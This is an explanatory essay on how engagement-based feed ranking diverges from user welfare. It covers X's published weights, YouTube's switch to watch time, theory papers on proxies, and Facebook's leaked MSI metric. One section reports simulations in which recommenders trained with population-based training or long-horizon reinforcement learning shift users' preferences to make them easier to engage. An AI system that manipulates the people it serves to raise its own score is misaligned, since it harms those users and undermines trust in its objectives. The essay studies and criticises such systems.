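# How the Harms of Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems Were Exposed

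## How feeds are ranked for engagement, and why engagement is a proxy

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X each run one, and billions of people read and watch what these systems select. They choose items mainly by predicting engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Nobody can measure directly what a user values, so the companies use engagement in its place. Over the past decade or so, former employees, courts, journalists and academics have gathered evidence on how far engagement differs from what users value, and on how much the companies knew about the difference.

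Facebook once listed posts chronologically. In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos got the same sports and music clips as everyone else, as the engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (YouTube, 2021). Instagram and Twitter (now X) began ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit in 2021. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues give these dates in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) and report that most large platforms now rank primarily by predicted engagement. Their review grew out of a day-long workshop with people from seven platforms, so it is unusually well informed, but a fair amount of it relies on what unnamed platforms reported about themselves.

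### How a feed gets built

X is the easiest platform to describe, because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to X (2026), some come from accounts the user follows, and a machine-learning model retrieves the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow. The most detailed public explanation of the code is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which a blogger wrote after reading the code with the help of AI, so its numbers may not be fully reliable. It reports that scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, of which the user sees 35. The system keeps the extra 15 because visibility checks remove some posts after ranking.

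Next comes prediction. For each candidate, X's model estimates about sixty separate things: how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. The system then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on item $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. Actions that signal annoyance get negative weights. For quantities such as viewing time, the predicted amount replaces the probability. The feed orders items by the total, called the ranking score. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm the same way, and add that the full version often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

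In the version of X's code that JOPR examined, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have already taken it, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes. If the model predicts a 5% chance that a user will like a post and a 1-in-10,000 chance that they will report it, the like term adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report term subtracts 0.0234.

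The system then adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score.

Platforms set the weights partly by A/B test, an experiment in which engineers change the product for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues write that a test usually runs for one to two weeks before launch. Platforms also withhold a team's new features from some users for six to twelve months and judge the team by the difference between those users and the rest. But testing every combination of weights would take far more long experiments than anyone can run, and the workshop found no consensus on how best to estimate the right weights. Platforms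 also keep changing them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of the code, the user Peter Mick reports that X's weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 a few months later.

The claim that "the platform maximizes engagement" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the ranking formula includes predicted clicks, that a feature ships only if clicks go up, that a team's goal for the half-year is more daily users, or that the whole company has that goal. A platform could add a term for quality to its formula and still end up with a feed built around engagement if its managers reject every version that lowers engagement in the two-week test.

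### Two posts

Take an invented case. Post A is a friend's account of her first week home after an operation. Post B is a stranger's false claim that the city plans to ban dogs from its parks. The platform has set four weights, and its model has made these predictions for one user:

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Probability, post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
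| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| **Ranking score** | | **0.56** | **0.98** |

Post A scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.56. Post B scores 0.08 + 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.98 and ranks first. Suppose the platform later asked this user to rate both posts out of five, and she gave A a four and B a two. She might well have commented on B to point out that it was false, but the formula gives a correction the same weight as a thank-you.

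B would still rank higher even if every prediction in the table were perfectly accurate. The problem comes from which outcomes the platform chose to predict and how it weighted them, so a more accurate model wouldn't fix it.

Although the numbers are made up, the pattern is real. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

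### Why engagement became the target

YouTube changed its measure of engagement early and publicly explained why. In 2011 its engineers were using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that users were hopping quickly from video to video instead of finishing long ones. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and keeps finding somebody in a bedroom talking about the match.

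In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. In its post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, including with "cleavage thumbnails", and said it would now suggest videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, counting time spent on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, and the company accepted the loss. Verma (2012) reported in *YouTube Search Ranks Videos Based On Watch Time* that YouTube was extending the change to search results by October.

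In the post, YouTube gave three reasons for wanting more watch time: it was a sign that viewers were happier, it meant creators had more engaged audiences, and it opened up more revenue for YouTube's partners. Only the first is about the viewer's good, and YouTube offered no separate measure of happiness to support it. In response to the new measure, some creators were already shortening their videos, hoping to hold viewers to the end, while others were padding theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics wouldn't work.

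Watch time has the same practical advantages as clicks. Platforms already record it for every user and every video. A model can learn from it within hours, whereas any effect on someone's sleep or friendships might take months to appear and would never reach the platform's logs. Watch time also brings in money, because a platform that sells advertising can show more of it to people who stay longer. Zuckerberg has denied before Congress that Facebook's goal was to increase the time people spend on it. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin contrast that denial with the company's own filings, where it has for years warned investors that revenue may suffer if users "decrease their level of engagement with our products."

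People also use ranked feeds more than reverse-chronological ones, which show the newest posts from followed accounts first. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These aren't clean tests of engagement ranking, because the ordinary feeds were also ranked on many other factors and the "chronological" ones typically kept some quality filters. But people consistently used the chronological feeds less, which gives companies a reason to keep the ranking.

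### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The goal here is user welfare, meaning how well a user's life goes, including what the user would endorse on reflection. Each study measures only part of it, such as mood, satisfaction or regret.

Much of the argument about feeds concerns the difference between revealed preferences, which observers infer from a user's behaviour, and stated preferences, which the user reports when asked. Platforms have relied on revealed preferences, and there is a decent case for doing so. It is easy to claim a preference, and someone who tells a surveyor that she wants documentaries but watches pranks every night may well want pranks.

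But behaviour depends heavily on how the choice is set up. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a lawsuit, compared two ways of letting people hide the like counts on posts. When users had to switch hiding on, 0.72% did. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The preference that users appear to reveal therefore depends on the default, which the company chooses. Stated preferences also have problems, discussed below.

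The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. On an unranked feed, for example, a post with many comments probably did interest people. But when a system picks a few dozen posts out of thousands by predicted comments, its picks will include many that draw comments for some other reason, such as being wrong or provoking an argument. Publishers then notice which posts get picked and make more like them. X now appears to be trying to counter this. By Mick's reading, it labels posts that fish for replies and has written a rule to leave predicted replies out of their scores, though he couldn't confirm that the rule was on.

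Engagement can fail as a proxy in two ways. One is that it leaves out something the user cares about. The dog-ban post ranks highest because the formula has no term for whether she thought it was a waste of time. The user's preferences don't change in this case, so the platform can in principle add the missing measure.

Optimization can also change the user. A system can raise engagement by finding posts that suit someone's existing tastes, or by showing her things that gradually shift her tastes and habits towards whatever is easiest to supply. The second can happen without anyone intending it. A Facebook employee described something close to this in a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues published. The employee argued that because ranking hides posts from people with whom a user shares no interests, adding a friend has almost no downside. Friending someone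 used to mean "I care about you" but comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday", and people share fewer personal things with the resulting crowd. This is one employee's argument, not a measurement, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, adjusting the predictions would not have caught the problem, because the users themselves had started to behave differently.

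The two failures need different evidence. Asking people about the posts they saw today can reveal an omission. It is much worse at revealing a change in the user, because the person answering is the one who has changed and may be quite content. For that, researchers need a comparison group and a long time, and they still face the question of whether the earlier or the later self should be the judge. (Theorists have built formal models of when engagement and welfare diverge.)

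### The platforms' case

The companies reply that engagement, properly measured, tracks value fairly well, and that the bad cases are bad for business too. Goodrow cites surveys showing that most YouTube viewers don't want borderline content, which comes close to breaking the rules, and says that many advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Goodrow also reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

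That last result is the strongest part of the argument, and Facebook found something similar. It gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, so clickbait and pages full of adverts ranked higher. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The early increase was misleading even as a guide to long-term engagement, so a company that cared only about traffic would have had reason to restore the quality terms.

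Goodrow also says that YouTube has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and cites flat-earth videos, which get far fewer views than others, as an example. This argument is weaker, because views depend on how often the system recommends a video, and YouTube had been demoting such videos since 2019. How people respond once they are shown a video is more relevant, and Zuckerberg's statement about Facebook is that people there engage more with borderline content. Both companies may be right about their own products.

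### Surveys and longer horizons

The results on clickbait suggest aiming instead for retention, which is whether people keep choosing to come back, measured for instance by daily active users. Someone who regrets her evenings on an app may eventually delete it. Platforms use many of their quality scores because they improve retention, and participants in the workshop generally believed that many types of quality score do so. Retention is a better target than clicks, but it still measures behaviour, so a user who returns every night out of a habit she would like to break counts as a success.

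The other corrective is to survey users. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime." Few people answer, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded, and check it against responses they held back. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 review's workshop said they used surveys of this kind.

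The formula can include a predicted survey answer as one more term. Suppose the model gives post A, from the friend, a 70% chance of a high rating from the user, and post B, the dog-ban rumour, a 20% chance. With a weight of 0.5 on that term, A rises to 0.91 and B to 1.08, so the rumour still ranks first. With a weight of 1, A gets 1.26 and B 1.18, so the friend's post ranks first. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction while giving satisfaction too little weight to change the order of posts.

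The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording. People asked whether a post angers them answer differently from people asked whether it would anger others. Few people answer below four on five-point scales, so one YouTube survey offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding." Surveys do have an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small number of very active users. The platform chooses at random whom to survey, so the sample doesn't have that bias.

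Surveys about single posts are easier to use than surveys about satisfaction with the whole product, where most ranking changes have effects too small to detect. For broad outcomes such as well-being, Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which would be unnoticeable in any one person and takes a very large sample to find. They warn that this does not prove feeds are harmless, partly because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, and partly because an experiment on individual users does not capture how publishers change what they make.

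Meta is the latest company to use surveys in its ranking. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to a question shown at random in the feed of short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) quotes the question as "How well does this video match your interests?" By Meta's own figures, reported by Social Media Today, the recommendations it had been tuning for years had previously achieved only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests. Meta says the new model has improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. If that holds up, it supports the view that engagement was a poor proxy and that Meta can correct for this without hurting the company.

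But the survey question is narrow. Someone with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that a run of diet videos matches her interests very well. Goodrow concedes a similar problem at YouTube, where a viewer may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the earth is flat, but the company still doesn't want to recommend it. In such cases, YouTube overrides both viewers' behaviour and their survey answers with the judgement of paid human evaluators.

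In 2026, X's published code is still built on a weighted sum of predicted actions. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported in October that X would stop relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies, but predicted likes, replies and shares all still have positive weights in the later code that Mick read. The release leaves out the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

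YouTube's current help page says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction." Its staff say there is no fixed formula to publish. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Beaupré, says the weight of each signal varies by person and moment, with time spent perhaps counting for more on a television and a like or dislike for more on a phone. That may be good engineering, but it means outsiders cannot check how much satisfaction counts when it conflicts with watch time.

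## What theory says about when engagement and welfare part

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set aside the simplest explanation for a feed that leaves people dissatisfied, which is that the company makes money from their time. They ask when a platform that wants only to make its users happy, but can observe only how much they watch, would still get things wrong. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has nearly emptied it. The host can't tell from the bowl whether she loved the chips or was hoping somebody would move them.

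### A user with two sides

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches a stream of items one at a time. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app and, when it gets the chance, whether to leave. Her impulsive side reacts only to the item she has just watched, and if that item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective side's preferences as what she really wants, which is a judgement about values as well as psychology.

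The model has four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value to her of an item while she still wants to be there.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side. The paper calls this moreishness.

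She watches one item for certain, wants a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on. On average, then, she watches $1+q+q^2+\dots = 1/(1-q)$ items that she wants, and each leaves her better off by $\bar v - W$. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. She watches one surplus item with probability $p$ and a second with probability $p^2$, which comes to $p/(1-p)$ surplus items on average. These give her nothing, and each costs her $W$. The expected session length $T$ and welfare $S$ are therefore:

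$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The user's reflective side can foresee the surplus items. If a visit would leave her worse off on average, she doesn't open the app, and engagement and welfare are both zero.

Set $W=1$, $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.5$, and suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness $p$ | Average items per session | Welfare per session |
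|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while their value to her falls to nothing. Engineers who ran an A/B test at each step would see longer sessions every time until, somewhere past 0.8, she stopped coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions keep getting longer until the user quits, so they are longest at the point where she gets no benefit. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

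Moreish content isn't always bad for her. Suppose items that hook people are also a bit more enjoyable, so that $\bar v = 3+p$. Her welfare then rises from 4 to about 4.17 as $p$ increases to 0.29, and falls to zero by the time $p$ reaches 0.85, where sessions are longest. A platform starting with a low $p$ would be right to pursue engagement for a while, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

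More generally, when the most engaging content differs from the best content, the engaging content must be more moreish, or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. An example of the second problem is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, and it can arise even for someone with perfect self-control. The paper also proves that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. So whether engagement is a good proxy for welfare depends on what the platform has to recommend.

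### Leaving something out of the target

A ranking score can also omit things that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a machine that optimizes such an incomplete objective. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, and the machine maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them.

Their main theorem also assumes that resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. It assumes that the trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, in the loose sense that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Finally, it assumes that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall a very long way, and that nobody revises the proxy. Under these conditions, the machine eventually drives welfare below any given level, whichever attributes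 the proxy includes and whichever algorithm does the optimizing.

The proof starts with all the possible states of the world that reach a given level of welfare. One of those states has the highest proxy score. From there, the machine can still raise the score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and using what that frees up to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The machine can therefore always do better on the proxy by letting welfare fall below the given level.

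Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content recommendation as their example. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall welfare is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chronological feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimization first brings all four to 5, raising the total to 20. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being have fallen to their minimum of zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an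 eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designer could have chosen as the proxy.

The theorem is a poor forecast of how bad any particular feed will get. Real feeds certainly omit things people care about, and attention is limited, but platforms don't push one fixed score to its limit. X keeps changing its weights, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that teams of people choose and evaluate a recommender's objectives. Welfare also probably can't fall without limit for someone who is free to leave, as the user in Kleinberg's model is. Her neighbours, who may have to live with the consequences of what she read, can't leave in the same way.

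I think the more useful part for feeds is the remedy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare can keep improving if the designer regularly revises the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, and if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the designer can respond. But the designer has to know the current state of the attributes the proxy omits. A platform that revises its weights every month and judges each revision by engagement doesn't meet that condition.

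A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding, even slightly, something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the real goal carries a large reward, $M$, but an agent that reaches it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at the intermediate step averages $M/20$ on the proxy, more than it would by going on, so optimization favours staying. The example isn't about feeds, but watch time is a reasonable analogy, because time on a site is useful to a viewer as a way to enjoy a video, and YouTube's 2012 system rewarded the time itself.

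### Changing the user

The models so far hold the user's tastes fixed. But a system that predicts clicks can also score better if its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. On a news feed, inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform audience. Reading a story might also make someone more interested in similar stories.

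A system that learns only from the immediate response to each recommendation isn't rewarded for the later benefit of changing its users, so it usually doesn't learn to seek that benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding population-based training would change that. In this second layer of training, many copies of a system learn in parallel, and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. In one test, the system had to predict two numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict later. Systems with ordinary training guessed close to zero, but those with population-based training and a large population often made the worse guess, which made later predictions easier.

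The researchers then built a toy news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically dominated the audience. The extra change in interests appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the results aren't evidence that news feeds change people's interests. They do show that the training method affects how much a system exploits such an effect, even if the measure of success stays the same. A/B testing resembles the second layer of training in that engineers compare versions after weeks of use and keep the one with better numbers. A version that had made its users more predictable could win, though Krueger and colleagues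 didn't test this.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead. They compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximize engagement over time. Their simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, which made users with those preferences easier to engage. The researchers valued each user's choices by her preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed with a random feed:

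| Preferences used to value the choices | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with a penalty for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of choosing | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but users' later choices had roughly no value when judged by their initial preferences. Penalizing shifts in preferences reduced that engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will work this way.

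A real platform can't observe its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them from records of choices. The inferred scores ranked the systems correctly overall but were too high for the unpenalized long-term system. The estimate of its score under users' initial preferences was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. Even to get these estimates, the researchers had to assume a rule for how preferences produce choices.

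There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing what people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a working platform that ran a temporary moderation campaign to promote social good. Users responded to the campaign, the recommender learned from their responses, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in what the recommender showed, though someone who saw only the engagement figures might well have concluded that the campaign had changed the users. The experiment confirms that a deployed recommender and its users can affect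 each other in lasting ways, but the evidence that a recommender will shift preferences to raise its own score still comes from simulations.

### Two users with the same log

Kleinberg's model also explains why outsiders, and even the platform, may struggle to find the gap between engagement and welfare. For two invented users, Ruth and Dan, a wanted item is worth 3.5 and the time each item takes is worth 1. Ruth has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5, while Dan has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.8.

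| Average per session | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted items | 5 | 2 |
| Surplus items | 1 | 4 |
| Total items, as logged | 6 | 6 |
| Welfare | 11.5 | 1 |

Ruth and Dan have the same average session length and the same probability of every individual session length. Each has a 10% chance of leaving after one item, a 13% chance of leaving after two, and so on, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change these probabilities. Collecting more session lengths wouldn't tell Ruth and Dan apart, and a platform that used session length to measure satisfaction would rate them as equally happy.

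A survey could distinguish Ruth from Dan by asking how much they had meant to watch. On average, Ruth would say five items and Dan two. The platform could also ask them to rate each session and then check how the ratings vary with session length, an approach Kleinberg and colleagues analyse in detail. In this example, a three-item session is worth about 5.1 to Ruth and 2.9 to Dan, while a nine-item session is worth about 17.1 to Ruth and slightly less than nothing to Dan. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish.

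An experiment could also tell Ruth and Dan apart. Suppose the platform inserts a prompt to take a break just before a randomly chosen item, giving the reflective side a chance to leave. Ruth would still want to continue five times out of six, and Dan only two times out of six. Retention could help too, because Dan would stop opening the app if the alternative use of his time became about 17% more valuable, whereas for Ruth it would have to become nearly three times as valuable. However, the model assumes that Dan's reflective side, and not habit, decides whether he opens the app.

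Real logs contain much more than session lengths, so a platform might hope to tell Ruth from Dan by when they watch or how soon they return. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted, and obtained usage data from 107 of them. A model using basic usage data identified the highly likely addicted users with an F1 score of at least 0.55, where 1 means finding all of them with no false alarms. If 27% of those 107 people were in that group, labelling everyone as addicted would score about 0.43. The usage data therefore carried some information about addiction, but not much, and the researchers still needed the survey to determine which users the model should identify.

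*(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) points out that a platform generally can't observe what opportunities people lose by using it or how they feel when they are away from it. It also argues that a mismatch between predicted and actual use could reflect either a problem with the user or an error in the algorithm. Researchers have therefore started to look beyond usage logs. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), for instance, uses the context of a session and data from wearable sensors to try to predict which sessions people will regret.

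### Possibility and prevalence

An obvious objection is that these models show only that harm is possible, not how many people are like Dan. Theorists chose the values of $p$ and $q$, and Carroll's team chose a simulation in which manipulating users increased engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues describe conditions under which optimizing for engagement works well. They also assume that the content doesn't change over a session and that users don't form habits.

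This objection holds against the claim that feeds make most users worse off, but not against the claim about logs, which a single example can prove. If two users can produce the same records while one gains far more than the other, the records alone can't establish which of them a platform is serving. That applies equally to a critic who cites long sessions as proof of addiction and to a company that cites them as proof of satisfaction. Inferring welfare from the records requires another measurement or an assumption about how behaviour relates to welfare.

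Recent theory has relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends Kleinberg's model to a user who can influence what the algorithm learns about her, and examines how far ahead she must look to steer it towards her own interests. If people do try to steer their feeds, logs become even harder to interpret, since someone might skip a video she would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. More hopefully, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) proves that, in its model, users who know that content influences them can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less, while still getting some benefit from the platform. This weakens the case that such shifts are inevitable, but the result depends on users noticing the influence and being able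 to cut back, which Dan finds difficult.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline system. This would turn a vague worry about manipulation into something measurable. But the result would depend on the baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to use a random feed, a chronological feed or no feed at all. The company that runs the feed is also best placed to make the comparison.

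## Leaked internal research at Facebook and Instagram

By 2021, Facebook had run many of the surveys and experiments an outsider would need to tell Ruth from Dan. The public knows about them mainly because of Frances Haugen, a product manager on the company's civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and similar problems. According to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021), she downloaded thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in May 2021. In a *60 Minutes* interview quoted by Snopes (2021), she said she had to "get out enough that no one can question that this is real."

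### How the documents came out

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) used the documents for a series called the Facebook Files, without naming her. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell their investors. On 3 October she gave her name on television, and two days later she testified to a Senate committee. Her lawyers also gave Congress a redacted set of the documents. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) describes how a consortium of news organizations obtained that set. A second wave of stories, known as the Facebook Papers, followed in late October.

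In CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, Haugen's lawyer argues that a public company may not lie to its investors or withhold material information. To make that case to the SEC, the lawyers had to show that Facebook knew one thing and said another. They didn't have to prove that its feeds had harmed anyone, which is much harder. They therefore picked out the most damaging sentences, so the complaints are a poor summary of the research.

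Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published batches of the documents between April 2022 and June 2023 in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, which puts the full collection at more than 1,300. The documents they list include surveys, notes announcing ranking changes, long arguments between employees, and results from "holdouts", the groups of users from whom Facebook withholds changes. One document is titled "What Happens If We Delete Ranked Feed?" Most of this work required control of the feed, so nobody outside the company could have done it.

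### A new number for the News Feed

The most complete account in the documents is of meaningful social interactions (MSI), the weighted engagement metric that Facebook adopted for its News Feed in 2018. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, trace it to a decline in engagement through 2017, when people commented, liked and reshared less. People had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook's teams studied the decline but, a data scientist admitted in a 2020 memo, "never really figured out why metrics declined." Their best guess was that professional video, which people watched without replying to, had crowded out posts from friends.

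In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, but also gave a business reason, which was that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are compatible, and for a while Facebook may have sincerely believed that optimizing one metric could both improve users' well-being and keep them on the app.

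Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how a team chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result.

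The weights were based partly on what users called meaningful and partly on what kept people posting. A comment could earn a high weight by encouraging the post's author to write again, regardless of its effect on readers. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the team didn't appear to have asked users about the content of the posts or comments.

Reporters who read the documents published slightly different versions of the points. The third version here comes from CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

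| Action | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary comment | not given | not given | 15 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Metz took her figures from a December 2017 note, which defined a significant comment as one with at least five different tokens (roughly words). CBS News reported that only comments, messages and reshares with photos, videos or links earned the 30 points. Facebook revised the metric often, so the reporters may have read different versions. Both reports give the same points for likes and reactions and the same top score of 30.

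Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were. Interactions between members of the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3. Suppose a stranger writes "you people make me sick" under a post. Under Metz's version, this is a significant comment because it has five different words, so it earns 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. A like from a friend earns 1, assuming that friends' actions count in full. The reduction for strangers was meant to keep the metric about personal relationships, but it was far too small because a significant comment was worth 30 times as much as a like.

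The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, though time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a November 2019 research note in which staff recorded increases in daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts differ on time spent, but both could be right if people spent longer in the feed and less time on the rest of Facebook, or if the tests used different comparisons.

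In April 2018, staff found that the metric was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by September they had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. That summer, data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Facebook took much longer to address this problem than the loss of users.

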